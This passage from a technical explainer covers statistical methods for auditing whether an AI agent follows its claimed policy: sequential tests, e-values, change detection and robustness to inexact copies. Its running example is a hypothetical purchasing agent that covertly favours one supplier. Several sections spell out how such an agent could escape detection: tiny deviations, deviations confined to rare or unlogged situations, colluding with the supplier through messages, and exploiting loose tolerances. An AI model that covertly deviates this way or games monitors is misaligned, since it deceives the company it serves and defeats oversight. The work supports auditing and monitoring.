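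An agent whose choices depend on prices or on its own earlier actions doesn't meet the independence condition. The limit on false accusations still holds, because its proof only compares the probabilities of whole logs, but the optimality theorem no longer applies. Tartakovsky and his co-authors describe a partial replacement, proved by the statistician Tze Leung Lai in 1981. Lai showed that Wald's test is still close to optimal for dependent observations when both error rates are very small, provided that the average log ratio per observation settles quickly enough on a constant that is positive under the deviation and negative under the claimed policy. An agent that favours C at a steady rate in each type of situation could meet this condition, but one that favours C for a week and then stops would not, because its average log ratio per order would fall back towards zero or below as the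 log grew.

### The alternative and the claimed policy

The miss rate of 5 percent and the average of 484 orders hold only if the deviating agent uses C with the probability the purchasing auditor suspected, 0.03. If the agent instead uses C with probability 0.02, twice what it claims, the same test accuses it only about half the time and takes an average of about 940 orders to reach a verdict. The fixed test with a limit of 22 would catch this agent even less often, so the problem isn't specific to Wald's method.

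Auditors seldom know that number. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the precise policy of a deviating agent is "rarely known in advance". Zhou and colleagues, who test whether an AI system performs below a required standard, begin with a likelihood ratio for which the user chooses the size of the shortfall beforehand. Both papers then cover many possible alternatives at once with e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the auditor stops.

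The test also requires the exact probability of every logged action under the claimed policy, because it is the denominator of each ratio. For the purchasing agent, this probability is 0.01 by assumption. For a commercial language model, it may be available only on the vendor's servers. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test of whether a reseller provides the model it advertises, based on which of several equivalent tools the model picks. The auditor can run the claimed version of an open model locally, but for a closed model has to estimate the claimed probabilities by repeatedly querying the vendor's own service.

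## Continuous monitoring when the deviation is unknown

Wald's test ends once it reaches a verdict. But a company may use its purchasing agent for years and want to monitor it throughout, without knowing how or when the agent might start to deviate. The auditor therefore needs a measure of evidence that stays valid after every order and doesn't require assuming that a deviating agent uses supplier C with probability 0.03.

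### Repeated significance tests

Suppose the agent places 100 orders a week, and every week the auditor runs an ordinary significance test on that week's orders with a false-accusation rate of 0.001. Over 20 years, the auditor runs 1,040 independent tests. An honest agent passes all of them with probability 0.999^1,040, or about 35 percent, so the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of falsely accusing it at least once.

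Testing the whole log so far each week doesn't solve the problem, as *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) explains. An honest agent's p-value falls below 0.001 with probability at most 0.001 if the week is chosen in advance. An auditor who stops at the first p-value below 0.001 has chosen the week because of its p-value, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The auditor could make each of the 1,040 weekly tests stricter by dividing 0.001 by 1,040. This controls false accusations, but the auditor could then accuse the agent only in a week when C received at least nine of the 100 orders. An agent that uses C with probability 0.03 has such a week about 0.3 percent of the time, so it would go undetected for about six years on average. Wald's test would need about five weeks of orders, because it accumulates evidence across weeks.

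### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the agent follows its claimed policy. It can be understood as the return on a one-dollar bet.

An imaginary bookmaker offers odds that are fair if the agent follows its claimed policy. A dollar on C returns 100 dollars if the next order goes to C, and a dollar on "another supplier" returns about 1.01 dollars if it doesn't. The auditor starts with one dollar and divides all the money between the two outcomes before every order. Putting 3 percent on C and 97 percent on the others multiplies the money by 3 after an order to C and by 0.98 after any other order. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios for the suspected probability of 0.03, so stating a deviation amounts to choosing how to divide the money.

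If the agent is honest, no way of dividing the money makes a profit on average. Even putting everything on C returns 100 dollars with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, an average of one dollar. If the agent deviates, an auditor who bets well will usually make a large profit, and the winnings measure the evidence against the claimed policy.

The auditor's running total is an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the auditor stops, as long as the decision to stop depends only on orders already seen. The auditor can therefore check the total every day, stop because the evidence seems strong, or continue because it is nearly strong enough.

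### Ville's inequality

The rule for making an accusation comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Let M be the auditor's money, b a threshold, and T the first order at which M reaches b. Suppose the auditor stops betting at order T, or at some later order N if M hasn't reached b by then. If the agent is honest, the auditor's expected money at the end is at most 1. In every history in which M reached b, the auditor has at least b dollars, and in all the others at least zero. So:

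1 ≥ expected money at the end ≥ b × P(T ≤ N)

Dividing by b shows that M reaches the threshold by order N with probability at most 1/b. This holds for every N, so it also holds for the agent's whole lifetime:

P(M ever reaches b) ≤ 1/b

An auditor who accuses the agent when M reaches 1/alpha therefore has a lifetime false-accusation rate of at most alpha. For a rate of 0.001, the threshold is 1,000, however many orders the agent places.

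de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, turn the inequality into an equation by adding the terms that the proof drops:

1 = b × P(T ≤ N) + V + D + R

V is the expected overshoot. D is the expected loss from any bets on worse-than-fair terms. R is the expected money at order N in histories where M hasn't reached b. For a likelihood ratio, R also equals the probability that an agent with the stated deviation is still unaccused at order N.

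In the purchasing example, D is zero because the odds are fair, and R shrinks towards zero because an honest agent's ratio does, which leaves only the overshoot. When an honest agent's ratio reaches 1,000, it ends up at about 1,440 on average, so the real false-accusation rate is about 0.0007. The auditor could lower the threshold to about 700 and keep the rate below 0.001, and would then need about 27 fewer orders on average.

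### Averaging over possible deviations

Ville's inequality limits the risk of falsely accusing an honest agent however the auditor bets, but an auditor who bets badly may never catch a deviating one. Suppose the agent claims to use C with probability 0.01 but actually uses it with probability 0.015. The auditor's bet on 0.03 is too aggressive for this agent. The logarithm of the evidence falls by an average of 0.0036 per order, so the evidence usually shrinks towards zero as orders accumulate.

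One solution is to divide the initial dollar among several deviations and bet each share separately. The table applies four bets to the log that led to an accusation under Wald's test, in which 16 of 525 orders went to C:

| Stated deviation: probability of C | Likelihood ratio after 525 orders |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 0.015 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 1,326 |
| 0.05 | 117 |
| Average of the four | 373 |

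If the agent is honest, each share has an expected value of at most a quarter of a dollar, so the total has an expected value of at most one dollar and Ville's inequality still applies. Gauthier and colleagues apply the same idea by averaging likelihood ratios over a prior, a set of weights the auditor assigns to plausible deviations before seeing the log.

The average is still well below 1,000, although the bet on 0.03 alone has passed it. If the true probability is 0.03, that bet has to grow to at most four times the old threshold, which takes about 105 more orders. But the auditor can now also catch an agent that avoids C, which Wald's test would usually have cleared.

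A wide prior lowers the average. If the auditor spreads the dollar evenly over every probability from 0 to 1, the average for this log is only about 25, because most of the money is bet on deviations too large to fit the log.

The auditor has to average the running totals, not the ratios for single orders. Averaging the four ratios for each order would be the same as betting on a single probability of 0.025, and the money would never shift towards the deviation that fits the log best.

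### Estimating the deviation from past actions

The auditor can use a plug-in method instead of spreading the money, estimating from earlier orders how often the agent uses C and betting on that estimate. In the same log, C received 4 of the first 200 orders, so the auditor would bet on a probability of 0.02 for order 201. C received 14 of the first 500, so the bet for order 501 would be on 0.028.

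If none of the first 50 orders goes to C, the raw estimate for C is zero, and an auditor who bets on it loses everything at the next order to C. The auditor can avoid this by starting with a guess and letting the data gradually replace it.

The plug-in method keeps the false-accusation guarantee because the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the order it applies to. Each bet then has an expected return of 1 under the claimed policy, whatever the earlier orders were.

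Now suppose the auditor looks at the order first and then chooses the deviation that explains it best. If the order went to C, the auditor chooses "always C" and gets a ratio of 100. If it went elsewhere, the auditor chooses "never C" and gets a ratio of 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01. For an honest agent, the expected ratio is:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × (1 / 0.99) = 2

The supposed evidence doubles on average with every order and can never fall. Two orders to C are enough to push it past 1,000, and even for an agent that never uses C it passes 1,000 after 688 orders, so the auditor would accuse every honest agent.

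A more tempting version of this mistake is to fit a single probability to the whole log and use it to calculate the likelihood ratio for the same log. With an honest agent, the expected ratio after 1,000 orders is about 40. Dividing by 40 corrects the test for exactly 1,000 orders but not for an auditor who may stop at any time, because the correct divisor depends on the length of the log. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that methods that fit the whole sample and then normalise generally don't produce valid e-processes, while methods that predict each observation from earlier ones do.

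### Compliance with a target policy

Gauthier and colleagues apply these tools to stochastic games, in which several agents act at the same time and their joint actions influence the next situation. One example is a market where today's purchases affect tomorrow's prices.

Gauthier and colleagues test whether each agent complies with a particular target policy. They would have liked to test whether the agents play an equilibrium, meaning that none could do better by changing its strategy alone, but in a stochastic game this would require knowing how the whole future would have unfolded after every possible change of strategy. Compliance is easier to test, and it is also what an accuser needs to test, with the claimed policy as the target.

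For each agent, the auditor keeps the running product of likelihood ratios from Wald's test. If the agent complies, the product is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so Ville's inequality applies even though the situations change and depend on earlier actions. With n agents, the auditor accuses any agent whose product reaches n / alpha, so the probability of any false accusation is at most alpha. The paper also proposes a procedure that instead controls the share of accusations that are false. When the deviation is unknown, the auditor averages over a prior on possible deviations, as in the paper's gridworld experiment.

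For repeated games in which the situation stays the same, Gauthier and colleagues have another test that needs only the payoffs, not the target policy's probabilities. Suppose the purchasing agent claims no particular probabilities, only that the company would not do better on average by always buying from supplier A. Let X be the value of the agent's choice minus the value A would have provided, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the claim is true, X is at least zero on average. After each order, the auditor can multiply the money by 1 − λX, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. But the auditor must know what A would have charged for orders it never received, and the guarantee assumes that the agent chooses in the same way in every round, independently of earlier rounds.

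### Scoring actions without any alternative

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy avoid alternatives altogether. Their test asks whether an agent's actions look like actions drawn from the claimed policy. It works as follows:

1. At every step, the observer draws an action from the claimed policy for the situation the agent faced. Over time, these draws form an artificial history to compare with the real one.
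2. The observer scores both histories with one or more score functions and averages the difference over time.
3. The observer generates further artificial histories, usually 50, and scores them in the same way. This shows how large the difference tends to be for an honest agent.
4. The observer fits a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to these differences and calculates an approximate p-value for the real history. The test rejects the claimed policy while this value is below 0.01.

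The first score compares the chosen action with the most probable one. The second compares the probability of the chosen action with the probabilities of other actions that the policy might have drawn. The third measures the overlap between the frequencies of the agent's actions and the average probabilities that the policy gave them.

In the first experiments, agents followed random sequences of probability distributions over 2, 10 or 20 actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each and gave the observer the correct policy in half of them. With most combinations of scores, the verdict was right at nearly every step, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds to process. The third score failed badly on its own because every agent's average action frequencies became almost uniform over a long interaction, so a wrong policy looked the same as the right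 one.

The other two scores also miss some deviations. If an agent claims to choose evenly among a hundred suppliers, both scores give every choice the maximum value of 1, even if the agent sends every order to C. Only the third score would reveal this. A test without an alternative still depends on someone's idea of what a deviation would look like, because the choice of scores determines which deviations it can detect.

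Further experiments used 78 small games and agents that adapted to each other. The test usually accepted correct policies but had mixed success in rejecting wrong ones. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that in many cases the observer never saw the situations in which the real and claimed policies differed. Accuracy improved when the other player acted at random, which created a wider range of situations, but it remained fairly low for agents controlled by neural networks. Likelihood-ratio tests have the same limitation. If the purchasing agent favours C only on very large orders, nobody can detect this from a log that contains no such orders.

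The error guarantee is too weak for an accusation. The reported accuracy is the share of steps with a correct verdict, which can be high even if most honest agents are rejected at some step. The p-value is also approximate. The method divides the height of the fitted curve at the observed difference by its maximum height, whereas an ordinary p-value uses the area in the tails. For a normal distribution, a value of 0.01 on this measure corresponds to an ordinary p-value of about 0.0024. This makes each check stricter than it appears but doesn't limit the errors from thousands of checks. Since the verdict can change at the next step, the test is better suited to raising a suspicion. The auditor can then specify the suspected deviation and test for it on new orders.

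### Adaptive audits and deviations that start late

An agent may follow its claimed policy for two years and 10,000 orders, then begin to favour C. By then, those orders will have reduced the auditor's dollar to about 10^-40 dollars. With a bet on 0.03, the auditor would need about 7,000 orders after the change to win back the dollar, and about 500 more to reach $1,000.

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by also dividing the money among possible starting times. Suppose the auditor reserves an equal share for each of the 1,040 weeks and doesn't start betting a share until its week arrives. The share for the week the deviation begins then has to grow by a factor of about 1 million, which takes about 1,050 orders instead of 7,500.

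In these audits, the auditor searches for a substantial group of cases on which an AI system falls below the required standard, and can use each result to decide where to look next. The e-process remains valid because the auditor chooses the group and the bet before seeing the next result. In the purchasing example, an auditor who noticed several office furniture orders going to C could examine more furniture orders next.

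In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues simulated a system that answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark and made it worse at chemistry. Among the methods that weren't told where the weakness was, the most successful estimated the failure rate from past answers and spread its bets over possible starting times. An auditor who already knew the location of the weakness needed only about 15 to 25 answers to detect it.

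They then tested a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system was required to agree with human annotators 83 percent of the time. It did so 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. The same method again did best among those without advance knowledge, and the auditor's search concentrated on the weakest categories.

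Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's search will find a weakness. A system passes the audit if the data refute this claim. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that did have a weakness, so a pass depends on how well the auditor searched. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid procedure can usefully test the opposite claim before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance.

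### Estimated likelihood ratios

All the bets so far use the exact probability of each action under the claimed policy. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) deals with a case where nobody knows the relevant probabilities. Its method is meant to stop an AI agent early if its final answer is going to be wrong. After every step, a second model called a verifier scores the agent's progress, and the test compares how likely these scores are in unsuccessful and successful runs.

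The method estimates this ratio from past runs with known outcomes. Because the estimate may be wrong, 1 / alpha is no longer a safe threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest ratio each one reached, and set the threshold high enough that few successful runs would exceed it.

They tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and general questions with three agents. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, they allowed a false-alarm rate of 40 percent and found:

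| Method | False alarms | Unsuccessful runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Estimated ratios with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Raw verifier scores | 60% | 84% |
| Verifier scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The Ville threshold slightly exceeded the permitted rate here and also failed on a mathematics dataset, probably because the estimated ratios were inaccurate. On that dataset, stopping runs early with E-valuator kept 86 percent of the agent's original accuracy and used 84 percent of the tokens.

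A false-alarm rate of 40 percent may be acceptable for stopping a run that someone can restart, but not for a public accusation. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred past runs were enough for their purposes. Because of how they divide the permitted error, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 would require more than 10,000 runs from agents known to be honest, and with fewer their method never raises an alarm. An auditor who can run the claimed policy can generate these runs. An auditor who has only learned an approximation of it has a more basic problem. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a learned model almost certainly differs from the real system, so the auditor learns almost nothing new from an alarm that the two don't match.

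## How the size of a deviation limits the speed of detection

Even an auditor who knows the claimed policy exactly and bets optimally must wait for evidence to build up. The wait depends mostly on how far the actual policy is from the claimed one, and small deviations take a very long time to detect.

### KL divergence and the average wait

A deviating agent's average gain per order, the KL divergence, takes its name from the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. To calculate it, we weight each action's log ratio by how often the deviating agent takes that action:

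KL = sum over all actions of actual probability × log(actual probability / claimed probability)

For a purchasing agent that uses supplier C with probability 0.03 instead of the claimed 0.01, the divergence is 0.03 × log(0.03 / 0.01) + 0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.99), or about 0.0132. It is zero only if the two policies are identical. It is infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action that the claimed policy rules out, since one such action proves the deviation. The divergence also depends on which policy the agent actually follows, so clearing an honest agent and catching a deviating one happen at different speeds.

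The auditor accuses the agent when the log total reaches log(1/alpha). Dividing this by the average gain per order gives the average wait, as it did for Wald's test:

average number of orders ≈ log(1/alpha) / KL

With alpha at 0.001, the numerator is 6.91. The table assumes that the auditor happens to bet on the right probability and keeps going until the test accuses the agent:

| Actual probability of C | KL divergence per order | Average orders until accusation | Extra orders C receives by then |
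|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0413 | 167 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 0.0132 | 525 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.0039 | 1,770 | 18 |
| 0.015 | 0.0011 | 6,310 | 32 |
| 0.011 | 0.000049 | 141,000 | 141 |

At 100 orders a week, the test would take about 27 years to catch the last agent. By then, it would have diverted more orders than the agents with larger deviations had when they were caught, though much more slowly.

Stricter protection for honest agents adds comparatively little delay. Lowering alpha from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the wait, because the wait is proportional to the logarithm of 1/alpha.

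### Why no other test is much faster

For an auditor who examines a fixed number of orders, n, the limit comes from the Chernoff-Stein lemma. If the auditor keeps the miss rate below a fixed level, such as 5 percent, the lowest possible false-accusation rate shrinks roughly like e^(−n × KL) as n grows. In the purchasing example, once n is large, every 175 or so additional orders reduce that rate by a factor of ten. The exponent is the same whether the permitted miss rate is 1 percent or 20 percent.

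The lemma describes very long logs. Taken literally, it implies that 525 orders are enough for a false-accusation rate of 0.001, but the fixed test needed about 1,000 to reach that rate with a miss rate of 5 percent. After 525 orders, a deviating agent's log total averages 6.9 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a fixed test needs more orders to catch deviating agents whose totals happen to fall below the average.

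*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a matching limit for auditors who may stop at any time. If a test accuses honest agents with probability at most alpha and is certain to accuse the deviating agent eventually, it needs at least log(1/alpha) / KL orders on average to accuse that agent. This holds for every alpha, provided the orders are independent and identically distributed. Wald's test without its lower boundary gets closer to this limit, in relative terms, as alpha shrinks.

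Let R be the log's likelihood ratio when the test accuses the agent, meaning that the log is R times as probable under the deviation as under the claimed policy. Averaging 1/R over the deviating agent's logs gives the probability that the test accuses an honest agent, which is at most alpha. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so log R averages at least log(1/alpha). Each order adds the KL divergence to log R on average, so the test needs an average of at least log(1/alpha) / KL orders.

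The auditor may care more about catching a deviation before a deadline than about an average. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, point out that the bet with the fastest long-run growth need not have the best chance of success before a deadline. Suppose the company must decide after 500 orders whether to keep its agent. The running bet on 0.03 catches a deviating agent by then about 53 percent of the time. Clerico and colleagues show that the best procedure for a hard deadline is essentially the Neyman-Pearson test for that date. Here, that test accuses the agent if C receives at least 14 of the 500 orders, which catches about 64 percent of deviating agents and keeps the false-accusation rate below 0.001. The drawback is that this test cannot catch an agent after it passes at 500 orders, whereas the running bet could still catch it later.

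### The inverse-square law

In the table, reducing the excess probability from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the wait about 80 times as long. For a small deviation of size d from a claimed probability p, the KL divergence is approximately:

KL ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p))

The wait is therefore proportional to 1/d², so halving a small deviation roughly quadruples the wait. Detecting an agent that uses C with probability 0.0105 would take about 556,000 orders.

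Gauthier and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that follows its claimed policy most of the time and another policy with a small probability ε. When they expand the KL divergence in powers of ε, the terms proportional to ε cancel because the action probabilities sum to 1 under both policies, so the differences between them sum to zero. The largest remaining term is proportional to ε².

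We can also see this by comparing the excess with chance variation. After n orders, a deviating agent has sent C an average of dn extra orders. Chance alone moves the count by about √(np(1 − p)), which grows more slowly than n. The excess becomes as large as the chance variation only after about p(1 − p)/d² orders.

Detection takes a little longer when the size of the deviation is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the actual policy may be arbitrarily close to the claimed one, then for some sequence of ever smaller deviations the wait grows at least in proportion to log log(1/KL) / KL, rather than 1/KL. The extra factor hardly matters in practice. It is about 2.3 for the agent with a probability of 0.011, and would be only about 3.3 for a KL divergence of one in a trillion.

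### Deviations that disappear in the log

Out of 10,000 orders, an honest agent sends C an average of 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. A deviating agent that sends each order to C with probability 0.011 sends an average of 110. The ten extra orders are only about one standard deviation, so about one honest agent in six would send C at least 110 by luck. A test with a false-accusation rate of 0.001 would catch the deviating agent only about 2 percent of the time. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test of the same log with that false-accusation rate can catch it more often.

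A longer log makes a given rate of diversion easier to detect, but an agent that adapts to the log's length can still divert more orders in total. Over a million orders, one standard deviation is about 100 orders, so an agent could hide ten times as many extra orders as in a log a hundredth as long, but they would have to make up a tenth as large a share of all orders.

Some deviations cannot be detected from what a log records, however long it grows. Suppose one order in ten is large, and the agent claims to use supplier C for 1 percent of orders regardless of size, but actually uses C for 10 percent of large orders and none of the others. C still receives 1 percent of all orders. If the log records only the supplier, and large orders arrive at random, the log has exactly the same distribution as an honest agent's. The KL divergence between the two distributions is zero, so no test of that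 log can do better than guessing. If the log also records the size of each order, the KL divergence is about 0.023 per order and the average wait is about 290 orders.

More detail doesn't always help. The agent might draw every supplier honestly but tell C in advance which orders it will receive, so that C can raise its prices on those. The record of orders and suppliers would look normal, so the auditor would have to find the messages or notice the higher prices.

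### Deviations in rare situations

When the agent's policy depends on the situation, the KL divergence does too. Gauthier and colleagues show how to combine the different values in a theorem about detection time:

average detection time ≤ (log b + c) / average KL

Here b is the threshold for an accusation, and c, which allows for overshoot, is the largest log ratio a single action can produce. The average KL weights each situation by the share of time a deviating agent spends in it. The theorem assumes that these shares are stable from the start and that the claimed policy gives a positive probability to every action the agent might take.

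The simple purchasing example has only one situation, and c is log 3, or about 1.1. The theorem then gives an upper limit of about 608 on the average number of orders, while the general lower limit is 525.

The published proof has a gap because it assumes that the chance of being in each situation doesn't depend on what happened before, which is generally false when the agent's actions affect later situations. In that case, the bound needs another constant to account for how long the effects of past situations last. The average KL divergence still determines the speed of detection once the threshold is high.

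This average explains why a deviation confined to rare situations can go undetected for so long. Suppose the agent uses C with probability 0.03 only for office furniture, which makes up 1 percent of its orders. The other 99 percent have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they add no evidence. The auditor still needs about 525 furniture orders, but collecting them takes 52,500 orders in total, or about ten years.

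That assumes the auditor already suspects that the deviation is in furniture orders. An auditor who divides the initial dollar equally among 100 product categories needs about 350 more furniture orders, for a total of about 87,500 orders. If the auditor ignores the categories, C's overall share rises only from 1 percent to 1.02 percent, which by the inverse-square law would take about 3.4 million orders to detect. Recording the situation is therefore worthwhile even when nobody yet knows which details will matter.

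A large deviation can still be detected quickly once its situation arises. If the agent always uses C for furniture, two furniture orders are enough to push the ratio past 1,000. But the weights in the theorem come from the deviating agent's behaviour, so an agent that can avoid situations that reveal its deviation can delay detection. An auditor who can place test orders can prevent this delay, provided that the agent can't tell them from real ones.

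### Experiments with grid games

Gauthier and colleagues tested the inverse-square law in two simulated games. The first was a simple form of soccer on a five-by-four grid, in which an attacker tries to carry the ball past a defender whose moves fail a quarter of the time. They computed equilibrium strategies for both players and added a small amount of random play, so that every action had a positive probability and no single move could prove a deviation.

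The deviating attacker mixed the equilibrium strategy with a timid one, which took 90 percent of the equilibrium probability of advancing towards the goal and shifted it to retreating or waiting. The timid strategy's share of the mix, ε, ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. Over 150 simulated trials for each value of ε, the average detection time followed the predicted 1/ε² curve.

The researchers fitted the curve to pass through the result for ε = 0.5, so the experiment tests how detection time changes with ε but not whether the predicted number of steps is correct. The monitor was also given the exact deviation to look for.

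In the second game, three predators hunted one prey on a ten-by-ten grid. All three were supposed to move at random, but one, the suspect, sometimes chased the prey. The monitor was not given the frequency of chasing, ε, so it averaged its likelihood ratios over five possible values. Detection times again followed the 1/ε² pattern, although only two of the seven true values were among those five. The accompanying theorem for a finite list of possible deviations assumes that the true one is on the list, but the experiment suggests that a rough list can be good enough.

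Both games used a threshold of 20, which allows a false-accusation rate of 5 percent. A threshold of 1,000 would make detection take about 2.3 times as long. In one published run of the second game, with ε at 0.6, the evidence passed 20 after eight moves and was back below 5 two moves later. The detection still counts, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that an honest agent's evidence reaches the threshold at any point.

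### Deviations that start late

All these waits assume that the deviation begins with the first order in the log. If it begins after 10,000 honest orders, the running bet on 0.03 needs about 7,500 more orders to detect it, instead of 525, because the bet first has to recover its losses from the honest orders.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. In the form that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give, the auditor updates a score after every order:

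new score = likelihood ratio of the latest order × the larger of the old score and 1

The score is the same running product as before, except that it restarts from 1 whenever it has fallen below 1, so years of honest behavior can't keep lowering it. When a deviation begins, the score is at least as high as a new test's would be. If an agent switches to 0.03, its score therefore reaches 1,000 after an average of at most about 525 orders.

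But every restart gives the auditor a new dollar to bet with and ignores earlier losses, so with unlimited restarts an honest agent is certain to reach the threshold eventually. Ville's inequality no longer applies, and the auditor can't hold the lifetime false-accusation rate to 0.001. Change detection methods usually guarantee a minimum average run length instead, which is the average number of orders before an honest agent sets off an alarm.

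The aim is then to minimise delay for a given average run length. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, measured the average delay under the least favourable starting time and preceding log. For a long average run length L, no procedure can have a worst-case average delay much below log(L) / KL, and CUSUM comes close to this limit. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when both policies are known. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a less pessimistic measure, the average delay among cases with no earlier false alarm.

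Shin and colleagues extend the method to cases where the auditor doesn't know the exact probabilities before or after the change. Their e-detectors add up e-processes that start at successive times, as if the auditor invested a new dollar before every order. If the agent is honest, the expected total when the auditor stops is at most the expected number of orders so far, so an auditor who stops when the total reaches 1/alpha waits at least 1/alpha orders on average.

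They applied this to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using only the points difference in each game and the assumption that it never exceeded 80. They tested whether the team's average points difference had risen from −1 or lower to more than 1. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the method detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

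For the purchasing agent, CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 runs for an average of roughly 150,000 orders before a false alarm. This is much longer than the guaranteed 1,000 orders, or ten weeks, because most restarts end almost immediately. Even so, an honest agent would have about an even chance of setting off an alarm within 20 years. To reduce that chance to 0.001, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to roughly 660,000, which increases the detection delay to about 1,000 orders. Dividing the initial dollar among 1,040 possible starting weeks took about 1,050 orders and gave a lifetime guarantee, so CUSUM loses most of its speed advantage when it has to protect honest agents almost as well.

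A company can keep the lower threshold if it treats the alarm only as grounds for suspicion. After an alarm, the auditor starts a new test with one dollar, uses only later orders, and accuses the agent if the total reaches 1,000. For an agent that switches to 0.03 and stays there, the two stages together again take about 1,050 orders. An honest agent would come under suspicion about 0.7 times in 20 years on average, and each suspicion would have at most a 0.001 chance of leading to an accusation.

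## When the claimed policy is known only approximately

The calculations for the purchasing agent assume that the auditor knows the agent's claimed probabilities exactly. In practice, an auditor usually gets them by running a copy of the agent, and the copy may behave slightly differently from the original even when nobody is cheating.

### Sources of error in the auditor's copy

Many providers save money by quantizing a language model, or storing its weights with fewer digits, which slightly shifts its probabilities. Even the same weights can behave differently on different chips. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on one type of graphics processor with the same models on another. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a test flagged a difference in about 14 percent of trials for two of the models and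 8 percent for the third.

Temperature can matter more. Suppose the agent's model chooses between supplier C and one other supplier, and picks C with probability 0.01 at temperature 1. It picks C with probability 0.015 at temperature 1.1 and 0.021 at 1.2. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *API-TAIL* that honest providers may also cut off unlikely tokens, penalise tokens that the text already contains, or add default instructions to the prompt, usually without documenting it.

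Sometimes the auditor can't run a copy and has to estimate the probability from samples. If the true probability is 0.01, an estimate from 10,000 test orders is typically off by about 0.001, and it is off by 0.002 or more about one time in twenty.

### How a small error breaks the guarantee

The limit on false accusations holds only if each order's expected ratio is at most 1 for an honest agent. Suppose honest agents send 1.2 percent of orders to C, but the auditor assumes 1 percent and bets on 3 percent. The expected ratio is 0.012 × 3 + 0.988 × 0.98, or about 1.004. The auditor therefore makes a small profit on average by betting against honest agents, so Ville's inequality no longer applies to the winnings.

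It does still apply to a power of them. With a true rate of 1.2 percent, the ratio of an order raised to the power 0.71 has an expected value of 1, which makes it a fair bet. The running ratio therefore reaches 1,000 with probability at most 1 / 1,000^0.71, or about 0.7 percent, instead of the intended 0.1 percent. The same calculation works for other errors, and the middle column shows what temperature would produce each one if the agent had only two suppliers to choose from:

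| Honest agents' real probability of C | Equivalent temperature, if the copy runs at 1 | Limit on lifetime false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 1.2% | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| 1.5% | 1.10 | 9% |
| 2% | 1.18 | 100% |

Above 1.82 percent, the evidence against an honest agent drifts upward, and the auditor eventually accuses every honest agent. At 2 percent this takes about 3,500 orders on average, or eight months at 100 orders a week. Raising the threshold from a thousand to a million only doubles the wait. A longer log doesn't help, because the error accumulates with each order. If many agents run on the same model, the error affects all of them at once.

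### Tolerating a range of honest policies

The auditor can restore the guarantee by testing a weaker claim. For the purchasing agent, the auditor could replace "the agent uses C with probability 0.01" with "the agent uses C with probability at most 0.02". This claim is the null hypothesis, the one the test tries to reject, and it is called composite because it covers more than one distribution.

To test this, the auditor compares the suspected probability of 0.03 with 0.02, the closest tolerated probability. Each order to C now multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and any other order multiplies it by about 0.99. The expected multiplier is exactly 1 if the agent's true probability is 0.02 and lower if the true probability is below that, so a threshold of 1,000 again limits the lifetime false-accusation rate to 0.1 percent.

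Tolerating rates up to 0.02 makes detection much slower. The KL divergence of 0.03 from 0.02 is about 0.0022 per order, compared with 0.0132 from 0.01, so catching an agent that uses C with probability 0.03 takes about 3,100 orders on average instead of 525. It would take about 1,170 if the tolerated rate were 0.015 and about 14,300 if it were 0.025. The log that led to an accusation under Wald's test, with 16 of 525 orders going to C, had a ratio of 1,326 against a claimed probability of 0.01, but only about 3.6 against 0.02.

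An agent that claims to send 1 percent of its orders to C but deliberately sends 1.9 percent is now almost safe from accusation. An operator who wants room to favour C therefore benefits from vague documentation. It would be better to set the range by measuring how much honest agents vary than by asking the operator how much tolerance it needs.

### Robust and tolerant tests

When only one probability is uncertain, the auditor only has to look at the edge of its range. A policy with many possible actions can be wrong in many ways at once. In 1965, the statistician Peter Huber dealt with this by replacing each hypothesis with a neighbourhood of all distributions within a fixed distance of a known one. He found that the test with the best worst-case performance is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test with a cap on how much any single observation can count in either direction.

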